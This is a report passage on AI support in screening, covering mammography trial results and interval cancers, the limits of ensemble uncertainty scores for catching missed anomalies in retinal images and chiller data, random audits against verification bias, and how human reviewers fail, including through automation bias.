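*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 with double reading, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2 per cent of women with the program and 2.0 per cent with double reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel,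 gives later results of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.0 with double reading, and reports that the program reduced reading work by 44 per cent. If that reduction counts only first and second readings, each examination with the program had 1.12 readings on average, so about one woman in eight had a second reader.

The panel also reports that 12 per cent fewer women in the AI group had an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether the new method was no worse than double reading, so the result is better evidence for dropping the second reading of low-scoring examinations than for a real fall in interval cancers.

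### Interval cancers

Detection rates count only the cancers that a programme finds. If a radiologist misses a cancer and nobody looks again, it does not appear in the results until the woman has symptoms or comes for her next screening. Interval cancers reveal some of these misses, including those in cases that no score selected for review.

Interval cancers also help show whether finding more cancers is beneficial. Suppose the interval cancer rate with ordinary reading in MASAI was 1.8 per 1,000 women, which is within the range of 0.7 to 4.9 that Ng's team cite for different programmes. A fall of 12 per cent would then prevent about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, although radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 would have been found at a later screening or perhaps never. Some of those found later would have grown, so finding them early could still help, but others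 might have been harmless.

Sensitivity can rise for the same reason. Programmes usually calculate it as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. In MASAI it rose by 6.7 percentage points. With the assumed 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000, sensitivity under double reading is 5.0/6.8, or 73.5 per cent. Finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 without preventing any interval cancers would raise it to 6.4/8.2, or 78.0 per cent. So about two thirds of the improvement would come from the extra detections alone, whether or not those cancers would have harmed the women.

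PRAIM and the Hungarian evaluation had no interval-cancer results when they were published. Eisemann's group expect to know more after two to three years of follow-up, which should also show how many of the 1,156 safety-net alerts that radiologists rejected were for cancers. The Hungarian evaluation followed women for only two to nine months. The service's reported sensitivity of 98.4 per cent in routine use therefore leaves out almost all the cancers that both the radiologists and the machine missed.

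Leaving out cancers that screening missed can greatly raise a sensitivity figure. In the English study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations and followed the women for 39 months. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7 per cent and the system 54.1 per cent. In the German simulation, a single radiologist reached 87.2 per cent. The programmes differ in other ways too, but much of the gap must come from the German data leaving out every cancer that was not found at screening.

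Google's system flagged 25.0 per cent of the interval cancers in the English study. A second look at those examinations might have led to earlier detection, provided that the reviewer saw the cancer. The system's threshold would also have to suit the local images. When the team ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

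Some interval cancers are not misses, because they grow after the screening or leave no visible trace on the X-ray. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. If other programmes are similar, even a perfect second reading of every negative would prevent only about a third of interval cancers. A fall of 12 per cent, if real, would then be more than a third of the largest reduction a second reading could achieve.

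Software can give a mammogram a high score without having found the cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers after screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The software had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A reviewer who looked only at the marked area in those 11 cases could well have confirmed the negative result.

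Many other interval cancers had low scores. In Norwegian data, about 45 per cent of interval cancers had Transpara's top score of 10, compared with 87 to 94 per cent of the cancers found at screening, depending on the version. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women with these interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version of Transpara gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, but not to more of the interval cancers.

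Cervical screening has a version of this measure. In Poland, 2.3 million women had smears between 2010 and 2012, and 1,460 invasive cervical cancers followed within three years of a woman's last smear. In 399 of these cases the smear had been normal, according to *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis*. Some of those smears probably contained abnormal cells that a second look could have found. In others, the person taking the smear may have collected no abnormal cells, in which case neither AutoPap nor a second cytologist could have corrected the result.

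## Missed anomalies that receive low uncertainty

Reviewers can find a missed anomaly only if its uncertainty score is high enough to flag it for review. In the retinal experiment of Tan and colleagues, the mixed ensemble missed about 2,705 referable images at ρ = 0.2. At the setting that flagged the most images, a nominal 15 per cent, MEAN flagged 5,169 negatives, about a fifth of all negatives. That still left 1,359 of the missed images, half of them, among the certain negatives. Roughly 1 in 15 of the images that nobody would have reviewed therefore showed referable disease.

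### Cases too close to normal

In the empty-ring example, a mild fault at radius 0.32 is just outside the healthy points. If five members place their boundaries at radii between 0.4 and 0.6, the fault is on the healthy side of all five. Every output is close to 0, as in case C, so MEAN is low and VAR is almost zero. Jin and colleagues report that, for this reason, disagreement was often less useful for SL1 cases in their experiments.

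The grades of the most uncertain retinal images fit this account. An SL2 image was about twice as likely as an SL1 image to be among the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty under MEAN, and 1.8 times as likely under VAR. Calling an SL1 image negative is not a miss in these data, but the pattern shows that uncertainty falls towards the healthy end of the scale.

Jin and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to lower the detection threshold τ, which helped the chiller detectors find more mild faults but also caused more false alarms. A chiller that records a reading every ten seconds produces 8,640 readings a day. If the permitted false-positive rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, false alarms on a healthy machine rise from about 86 a day to 864, though many would come in long runs that a technician could handle together.

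Lowering the threshold τ also does not change VAR when the members give graded outputs, because the VAR formula does not include τ. Case C, where all five members output 0.02, reaches a person only if τ drops below 0.02 or the review list is long enough to include it.

The second remedy is to add some early cases to the training data. Tan and colleagues' counts for the mixed ensemble with MEAN show how much this helped:

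| ρ | Early-disease images kept (approximate) | Misses before review | Misses left, 5% setting | Misses left, 15% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,900 | 2,705 | 1,918 | 1,359 |
| 0.4 | 3,900 | 2,368 | 1,587 | 1,087 |
| 0.6 | 5,800 | 2,391 | 1,664 | 1,113 |
| 0.8 | 7,700 | 2,250 | 1,674 | 1,189 |
| 1.0 | 9,700 | 2,200 | 1,630 | 959 |

The first 1,900 or so extra images removed 337 misses, and the next 5,800 removed only 168 more. The last two columns are harder to compare across rows because the number of flagged images also changes, but at 15 per cent the first and last rows have nearly the same review load. Even with every available early image, 959 missed cases would never have reached a reviewer.

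Labelled early cases also take a lot of work to obtain. About 22 per cent of the Kaggle photographs show mild or moderate disease, so a clinic with similar patients would have to grade almost 9,000 photographs to obtain 1,900 early cases. It would also have to grade photographs that its detector had classified as normal, because collecting only the early cases that the detector had found would add examples of what it can already recognise.

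### Blind spots that all members share

An anomaly can also get a low uncertainty score because no ensemble member has learned to recognise its signs. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* explains that averaging the members' predictions cancels their errors only if those errors are not strongly correlated.

Suppose each of the five members of an ensemble misses 40 per cent of mild faults. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same fault only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵). But suppose the training data contain nothing resembling 30 per cent of the mild faults, so every member misses those, and each member independently misses 14 per cent of the rest. Each member still misses about 40 per cent overall, but all five now miss the same fault about 30 per cent of the time, and increasing the ensemble to fifty members would not lower that rate.

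The networks in the mixed retinal ensemble could have shared errors for several reasons. They all started from ImageNet weights, and for their first 130 passes through the data they trained only on healthy eyes and eyes with severe disease. Their early-disease examples then came from the same retained set. If that set lacked some faint early sign, none of the networks could have learned it from those examples.

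In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement between networks gives extra warning on unfamiliar data, though they did not count shared errors. They built ten ensembles of five networks for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They compared the networks' outputs on ordinary test images with their outputs on shifted images, which came from new collections or had artificial damage such as blur and fog.

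The members disagreed more on the shifted images, as they should, but each member was also less certain. The researchers separated the disagreement from the members' average uncertainty using the variance identity from earlier in this report (for two classes, their version doubles every term). Among images with the same average uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. The differences were at most a few percentage points, and some were not statistically significant.

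So if every member is confident about an unfamiliar image, there is no reason to expect them to disagree more than they would on a familiar image about which they are equally confident. This also weakens, but does not rule out, one possible explanation for VAR's success on unfamiliar chiller faults, that such faults often split the members as in case B. The results are averages over everyday photographs, and Abe and colleagues say they may not apply to ensembles of trees.

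What does the variance measure, then? Let *z* be 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal case. The average squared error of the members exceeds the squared error of their average by exactly the variance:

(1/*K*) · Σ (ŷₖ − *z*)² − (ȳ − *z*)² = (1/*K*) · Σ (ŷₖ − ȳ)².

In case B, the right-hand side is 0.130. Averaging reduces the squared error by this amount whether the case is an anomaly (from 0.723 to 0.593) or normal (from 0.183 to 0.053). The variance therefore measures how much averaging helps but does not show which members are right.

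Abe and colleagues found that a larger network brings much the same gain as an ensemble. They compared four ResNet-18 networks with one network of a similar design that was four times as wide. The two were about equally accurate, and they improved on a single ResNet-18 on many of the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Ensembles of different architectures were about as accurate on shifted images as one would predict for a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images, so combining architectures did not make them unusually robust.

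Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a similar result for a simplified network. Its first layer is random, training adjusts only the last layer, and there are more adjustable weights than training cases. An infinite ensemble of such models gives the same output as one infinitely wide model. The variance among the members is the expected squared difference between one member and that infinitely wide model. This variance is not, in general, a measure of uncertainty in the usual statistical sense.

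The theorem covers models that predict a number and are trained with little or no penalty on large weights, so it applies to a fault classifier only by analogy. In experiments on house prices, ordinary neural networks showed the same pattern less sharply. If the pattern also holds for a fault detector, adding members to the ensemble moves its average prediction towards that of a single larger network. A bigger ensemble will then not help detect a mild fault that the larger network would classify as normal.

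*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* nevertheless describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard. The two views are compatible because the benchmarks behind this description compare ensembles with approximate Bayesian methods such as dropout, not with a larger network of equal accuracy. Abe and colleagues also agree that an ensemble reliably improves on its individual members. But to fix a blind spot that comes from the data, a developer needs different data, such as photographs from another clinic or readings from a sensor that responds to the missed fault.

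### Unfamiliar diseases, faults and sensors

Jin and colleagues studied only mild forms of known anomalies, and speculated that the training data already contain some of the knowledge needed to detect them. The data may contain none for a new kind of fault, and an operator can't easily tell in advance which new faults will be hard to detect. When Tan and colleagues left out parts of their power-system data, the detector still found nearly all the faults for two of three locations, five of six impedance values and three of four fault types, but it had trouble with the remaining one in each category.

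Tan and colleagues tested their retinal-image ensembles on 10,000 unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet and 10,000 from CIFAR-10. All three kinds of ensemble gave most of these pictures higher uncertainty scores than the retinal images. The researchers concluded that the ensembles would recognise unfamiliar inputs well, and that early disease may be the harder problem.

However, the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar retinal diseases. A photograph of a dog differs from one of a retina almost everywhere, so a simple check of colour and shape could reject it. A retina with an unfamiliar disease has the same round outline, blood vessels and optic disc as the training images, and may differ only in a small area. For instance, glaucoma damages the optic nerve but may not cause the small haemorrhages that a network uses to recognise diabetic retinopathy. Every member might then output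 0.02, and the patient would get a confident "normal" result.

A more relevant test uses other retinal diseases. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, published in *Nature Communications*. They trained a network on photographs of nine retinal conditions. For each condition *k*, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, which is zero or more, and the uncertainty is

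*u* = 9 / (9 + Σ *e*ₖ).

The uncertainty, *u*, is 1 when there is no evidence for any condition and 0.1 when the evidence totals 81. Images with *u* above a cutoff go to a person. The researchers report that the network gave high uncertainty to images of retinal diseases outside the nine conditions, poor-quality photographs and pictures of things other than retinas.

This is better evidence than a test on everyday photographs, but it covers uncertain predictions of every kind. Assessing missed disease would require the number of images of unfamiliar diseases that the network confidently called normal. The formula does not prevent such errors, because a detector that has learned to associate clear vessels and a healthy-looking disc with "normal" can produce strong evidence for that label when a disease leaves both unchanged.

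A new or faulty sensor can have the same effect. If the condenser flow meter in the opening example is stuck at the normal 270 gallons a minute, every member receives a normal reading for the measurement that best indicates a mild loss of flow. The members can still detect the fault from its smaller effects on temperature and pressure, but if those are too weak, all of them will classify the chiller as healthy. A second meter would help, but additional members would only receive the same faulty reading.

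### Unequal benefits for different groups

Review may also help some groups of patients less than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) let classifiers decline their least confident predictions on five image and text datasets, including one of chest X-rays, and measured accuracy on the remaining predictions for each group. Average accuracy improved, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

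Declining to classify uncertain cases can lower accuracy on the remaining cases in a group if the classifier is wrong about most of that group. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of the anomalies in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Group B might be patients photographed with a camera that was rare in the training data, or patients with early disease. Suppose also that the anomalies' scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the detector declines every case within one standard deviation of the threshold. Among the anomalies it still classifies, accuracy rises from 90 to 98 per cent in group A but falls from 40 to 32 per cent in group B.

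Sending only the uncertain negatives to a person avoids part of this problem, because extra review cannot create a miss if the reviewers are right. With the same two groups, and review of every negative within one standard deviation below the threshold, the result is:

| Group | Anomalies missed before review | Share of those misses sent to review | Anomalies missed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
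| A | 10% | 89% | 1.1% |
| B | 60% | 62% | 23% |

Review reduces missed anomalies in both groups, and the gap between their rates shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 22. But a patient in group B was 6 times as likely as one in group A to have a missed anomaly before review, and is 20 times as likely afterwards. The service has become more equal by the first measure and less equal by the second, so a programme should report each group's rate.

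Tan and colleagues say they do not know whether uncertainty estimates reduce or strengthen a detector's biases, and they report no results by patient group. Jones and colleagues found that declining uncertain cases improved accuracy for every group when classifiers were trained to reach similar accuracy across groups. That training requires group labels and enough examples from each group, but images of early disease are scarce.

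### A random audit of the certain negatives

None of these causes is visible in the uncertainty score. To estimate how many anomalies remain among the negative predictions with low uncertainty, a programme has to check a random sample of them, much as American laboratories must do with negative smears. Such an audit also covers the cases the system is handling now, whereas a conformal guarantee relies on calibration cases that may be out of date.

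Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen negative predictions with low uncertainty and find no anomaly. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of anomalies among such predictions is the *p* at which (1 − *p*)^3000 equals 5 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. A million such predictions could therefore still include up to about 1,000 missed anomalies.

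| Anomalies found in 3,000 audited cases | 95% upper bound | Possible misses in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 3,500 |

The audit puts an upper limit on the share of low-uncertainty negatives that are wrong. To learn what share of all anomalies it misses, the programme has to combine this limit with the number of anomalies it has found. For example, 1,000 missed anomalies are 1 per cent of the total if the programme found 99,000 in the same period, but 20 per cent if it found 4,000.

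The bound of 0.10 per cent assumes that the auditors recognise every anomaly. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the bound rises to about 0.125 per cent. An overall audit can also miss a problem in a small group. If only 150 of the 3,000 cases come from patients photographed with a new camera, finding no anomaly among them shows only that the share of anomalies in that group is below about 2 per cent. If the new camera is a concern, the programme should audit more of its images.

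A high error rate among low-uncertainty negatives takes far fewer checks to discover. If 1 in 15 of these predictions is wrong, as in the retinal experiment, a random audit of 44 such images has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missed case.

### Estimating errors when only some cases have a true label

Without an audit, reviewers learn the true label only for cases that the detector called positive or uncertain. Error rates calculated from those cases alone are misleading, a problem known as verification bias.

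In the invented example from the opening section, with all numbers multiplied by ten, the detector finds 700 of 1,000 anomalies and calls the other 300 negative. Reviewers check 500 uncertain negatives and find 150 of the misses, which leaves 150 among 9,600 certain negatives. A manager who counts only the checked cases sees 850 anomalies, of which the detector missed 150, and calculates a false-negative rate of 18 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent. If the uncertainty score flagged fewer of the misses, the calculated rate would be even lower and the detector would look better.

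A random audit makes it possible to correct the estimate. Suppose reviewers also check one in ten of the certain negatives, 960 cases, and find 15 anomalies. Simply adding these to the total gives 165/865, or 19 per cent, which is still far too low. Each audited case has to represent the ten from which it was drawn, so the programme weights each case by the inverse of its chance of being checked:

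estimated misses = Σ *z*ᵢ/πᵢ.

The sum runs over the checked negatives, and *z*ᵢ is 1 for an anomaly and 0 otherwise. The programme checks case *i* with probability πᵢ, which is 1 for an uncertain negative and 0.1 for a certain one. The estimate is 150/1 + 15/0.1 = 300, and 300/1,000 gives the correct rate of 30 per cent.

The number of anomalies the audit finds will vary around 15, and each additional or missing anomaly changes the estimate by 10. The estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of about 37, so the estimated false-negative rate will usually be between 25 and 35 per cent. A larger audit would narrow that range. The programme may also check some low-uncertainty negatives more often than others, such as those from a new camera, as long as it records each case's probability of being checked and uses it to weight the results. If some cases have no chance of being checked,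 their πᵢ is zero and no weighting can recover their errors.

The same bias affects retraining. If developers add the checked cases to the training data and keep the "normal" label on the unchecked ones, the 150 anomalies among the certain negatives are used as examples of normal cases. The new detector then learns to call similar cases normal with more confidence, so they are less likely to reach a reviewer next time. If developers leave out the unchecked cases instead, the training data contain no certain negatives.

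After an audit, developers can train on only the checked cases and weight each case's loss by 1/πᵢ. The 15 anomalies from the audit then have the same total weight as 150 unweighted ones. A network can easily memorise 15 heavily weighted images, so developers may need to pool several audits before retraining.

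## What human reviewers do with uncertain negatives

Review lists and random audits both depend on people recognising an anomaly when they see it. The Berkeley simulations assume they always do. In experiments, radiologists, hospital clinicians and lay volunteers often failed to correct mistakes, and the way a case reached them affected how often they failed.

### When reviewers make mistakes

If one reviewer decides alone and recognises 80 per cent of missed disease, 656 of the 820 misses that MEAN flagged among the retinal images get the right label, as calculated earlier. If the same reviewer wrongly calls 10 per cent of the other 1,465 or so flagged images positive, there are also about 147 new false alarms. (Both rates are invented.)

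Tan and colleagues' scheme would correct fewer missed cases. The model has called every flagged image negative, and a second diagnostician settles any disagreement between the first and the model, so a missed case is corrected only if both people recognise the disease. A programme could instead give the second reviewer the images that the first called negative, so that either of them could call an image positive.

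| Who decides on the flagged negatives | Readings | Misses corrected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2,285 | 656 | 147 |
| Second reviewer settles disagreements with the model | 3,088 | 525 | 15 |
| Second reviewer rereads the first reviewer's negatives | 3,768 | 787 | 278 |

The last two rows differ by 262 corrected misses, while MEAN flagged 150 more misses than VAR. The rule for settling disagreements can therefore matter more than the choice of uncertainty score.

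These counts assume that the two reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that every reviewer recognises the same 60 per cent of the missed cases and has an even chance on each of the rest. Each reviewer still recognises 80 per cent on average, but the second row rises to 574 corrected misses and the third falls to 738, because a second opinion adds less when both reviewers struggle with the same images.

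Reviewers can also dismiss a correct positive. The ensemble correctly called about 5,000 referable images positive. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, two reviewers who each recognise 80 per cent of referable images would wrongly overrule about 200 of those calls, with or without the extra review. If these 200 are counted as misses, the extra review would reduce misses from about 2,905 to 2,380, or by 18 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the simulation.

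Real second readers have done worse than 80 per cent. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists give second readings of mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. The first reader was either another radiologist or a commercial program, and the second reader saw the first reader's marks and had the last word. (The team's affiliations include the program's maker, Hera-MI.) Counted by breast, there were 1,760 second readings:

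| First reader's result | Readings | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Correct negative | 998 | 55 (6%) |
| Detected cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |

The second readers found 20 missed cancers and dismissed 13 that the first reader had found, so the number of misses fell only from 52 to 45. If reviewers of the flagged retinal images performed at the same rates and made the final decision, they would correct about 315 of the 820 misses and raise about 81 false alarms.

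The 38 per cent is a rough figure because the 52 misses come from at most 23 different cancers, several of them read more than once. Nobody had told the second readers that a negative was doubtful, and they may have taken a mammogram without marks to mean that there was nothing to find.

### Cases that are hard for both

A reviewer's average accuracy overstates what review can achieve if people and models struggle with the same cases. Review can only improve results on flagged negatives that the model got wrong, so the relevant measure is the share of those errors that reviewers catch.

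*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested human review of uncertain predictions using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An ensemble of models classified each photograph by whether it contained an animal, and deferred to people when its score fell in a middle range, as it did for about 1 per cent of photographs. The researchers recruited 198 lay participants online and showed each 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the ensemble was wrong on half.

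On the full collection, an individual volunteer's label was right about 96 per cent of the time. On the deferred photographs, participants who received no message about the ensemble were right 58.4 per cent of the time. This comparison is loose, because these were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many of the ensemble's mistakes. Within the experiment, where the comparison is cleaner, participants who did not see the ensemble's answer were right on 66.3 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5 per cent of those it had got wrong, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

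Doctors show some of the same overlap, although trained reviewers should do better. *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks* (Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues, 2020) used test-time augmentation to compute uncertainty on retinal photographs, and found that experienced physicians also had difficulty with the cases on which the network was uncertain. The uncertainty score evidently responds to something real in the image, but the finding also weakens the case for giving each of those images to only one doctor.

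One can also train a model to predict the doctors' disagreement itself. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, did so on retinal photographs that usually had one to three doctors' grades each. On more than 20 per cent of the images, the grades differed over whether the patient needed a referral. The researchers compared two methods:

1. Train a classifier to predict the spread of grades, then compute an uncertainty score from its output.
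2. Train a model on the images to predict directly whether disagreement is high.

The direct method ranked an image with high disagreement among doctors above one with low disagreement 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the best classifier. There is a theoretical reason for this small gap. Doctors often know things about a patient that the photograph does not show. A classifier averages over this missing information, which makes it too uncertain about cases on which informed doctors would agree.

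In their simplest example, two diagnoses are equally common, and a single measurement is centred on −1 for the first and +1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors see the measurement, but the model is given only its size, without the sign. At +2 or −2, doctors choose the likelier diagnosis 98 per cent of the time, and two doctors disagree in only 3.5 per cent of cases. At +0.1 or −0.1, they disagree in 49.5 per cent. A classifier that predicts the diagnosis has to output 50:50 whatever the size of the measurement, so any score computed from its output is the same for easy and hard cases. A model trained on the disagreements can learn that doctors usually agree when the measurement is large. MEAN and VAR are both computed from classifiers' outputs, so neither directly measures how hard a case is for a doctor.

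Raghu and colleagues also had a smaller set of images that three specialists had discussed and graded by consensus. Among the images that most individual doctors had graded "no retinopathy", they identified those the specialists had graded as diseased. The best direct model ranked such a missed case above a correct negative 84.6 per cent of the time, against 81.3 per cent for the best classifier. The missed cases include mild disease that would not need a referral.

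Their ranking of cases by how far individual grades differed from the agreed grade was about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades. A screening program could therefore use this kind of score to decide how many people should read an image, sending an uncertain negative to one reviewer if doctors are likely to agree on it and to a panel if they are likely to disagree. Developers would need several grades for each training image, which most collections don't have.

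### Rare anomalies are easier to overlook

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this with radiologists at a Boston hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

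| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, but can still tell cancer from normal tissue equally well. That alone fits these numbers poorly. The standard model assumes that the reader's suspicion follows one normal distribution for cancers and another, with the same spread, for healthy cases. Under this model, readers who find 70 per cent of cancers with 20 per cent false alarms could reach 88 per cent only by accepting about 42 per cent false alarms, but the laboratory figure was 27 per cent.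 With 50 cancers, this discrepancy may be due to chance, but the radiologists may also have read more carefully in the laboratory because they knew it was a test. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, and argue that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Readers' expectations have a similar effect. According to *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT*, the original reports missed 64.3 per cent of 84 breast cancers that were visible on chest scans. Three radiologists who reread the scans, knowing that the patients had later been diagnosed with breast cancer, reached accuracies of 81 to 90 per cent. A reviewer who receives a scan flagged as an uncertain negative has less reason to expect cancer than those three radiologists had, but more than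 someone reading a routine scan.

More attentive reading could help, since nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect, according to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review for radiologists.

A good uncertainty ranking should therefore both select the right cases and make anomalies common enough on the list that reviewers keep looking for them. Of the flagged retinal images, 36 per cent showed missed disease, close to the rate in the laboratory condition. The Hungarian reviewers found a cancer in 1 of 92 flagged cases, close to the rate in the clinical condition. Cancers were far rarer among the examinations that the German software had labelled normal, so radiologists may have missed some there because of their rarity as well as the label.

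Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work in which showing people a burst of images with many targets before they searched for rare ones reduced the effect. Nobody had tried this in a clinic when they wrote. A programme can also keep adding known cases to the list. If 1 per cent of the uncertain negatives are anomalous, adding ten known anomalies to every hundred cases raises the share of anomalies to 10 per cent and the amount of reading by a tenth. In Boston, a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on an inserted case learned at once that it was a test. A programme could also tell reviewers which inserted cases they had missed, and use the results to keep a running estimate of their recognition rate. The Boston team recommends inserted cases for this kind of quality check, but did not test whether radiologists improve with the feedback.

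### Showing the machine's answer

Many reviewers see the machine's conclusion before they decide, which can help when the machine is usually right. In a reader study summarised by Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, doctors detected 79 per cent of moderate or worse retinopathy unaided and 88 per cent when they saw a model's grades. They detected 89 per cent when they also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the grade, but the heatmap made them less accurate on eyes without retinopathy.

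That benefit cannot apply to uncertain negatives. The machine labels them all "normal", so it is wrong on every case the review is meant to catch. Bondi and colleagues found that on photographs the ensemble had misclassified, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 per cent of the time, 8.7 points below those who saw no message. A correct prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the ensemble when it was right, so its predictions could change more of their answers when it was wrong. They also followed it more when they were unsure of their own answer.

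The obvious remedy is to hide the answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which may have any combination of three causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease), and chose treatments. Each clinician worked as follows:

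1. The first three cases came without any machine prediction.
2. The next six came with a model's score for each cause, and three of these included at least one potentially harmful prediction.
3. For a random half of the clinicians, the survey replaced those predictions with the words "the model defers to you".

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the deferral system was nearly perfect. To imitate some error, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11 per cent of those withheld. The results below cover only decisions for which a prediction was, or would have been, withheld.

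| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine in use | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Showing reviewers a deferral message instead of a wrong prediction removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment, which is the error that matters for reducing missed disease.

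Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. In an exploratory analysis, the share of untreated conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

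The cases without a machine always came first, which is one weakness of the design, because tired or hurried clinicians might treat less towards the end of a survey regardless of the machine's output. The comparison between the two machine groups avoids this problem because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. The figures for those groups were 41 and 42 per cent.

On the wildlife photographs, by contrast, a deferral message improved accuracy. Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message and 61.9 per cent when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate. Each participant saw all four kinds of message in mixed order, so tiredness cannot explain the gain.

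The conflict may arise because the two tasks involved different numbers of predictions per case. The model either gave or withheld a single prediction for each photograph, whereas each patient called for three, and the clinician saw some of them beside a blank. A retinal programme that looks only for diabetic retinopathy resembles the photograph task. A chiller detector that shows scores for five of six faults and withholds the sixth resembles the patient task, and its operators might well conclude that they can ignore the fault with no score.

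Hiding the model's answer is also harder for uncertain negatives than in either experiment. If only negatives are flagged, a reviewer who sees "the model was uncertain" knows that the model predicted "normal". A programme could avoid this by putting the positives and the uncertain negatives into one unlabelled queue. In the opening section's invented example, mixing the 50 uncertain negatives with the 90 positives gives a queue that is 61 per cent anomalous. Reviewers would then have no model answer to defer to, and they would not be working through a list of mostly healthy cases, which can become boring. However, they would lose any marks that show where to look, and I know of no trial of such a queue.

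Telling reviewers where an opinion came from may help too. In the mammography experiment, the reported rate at which second readers corrected the first reader's errors was 13.6 per cent when the first reader's identity was hidden and 19.1 per cent when it was disclosed. Neither rate matches the counts given earlier, in which second readers corrected 48 per cent of the errors, or 12 per cent of all readings. Sossavi and colleagues also found that second readers were about twice as likely to reach the right final decision after a program's first reading as after a person's, if the first readings were equally correct. They attribute this mainly to second readers rejecting the program's false alarms, so the finding offers little evidence about cancers the program missed.

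### When the review is an inspection

A reviewer who looks again at the same image has the same evidence as the model. A technician sent to a chiller can collect new evidence, which makes shared difficulty much less of a problem. In the opening example, a portable flow meter with an error of 3 per cent is off by about 8 gallons a minute, so it can easily detect the missing 27, however normal the chiller's recorded data look. (A clinic can do something similar by taking another kind of scan.)

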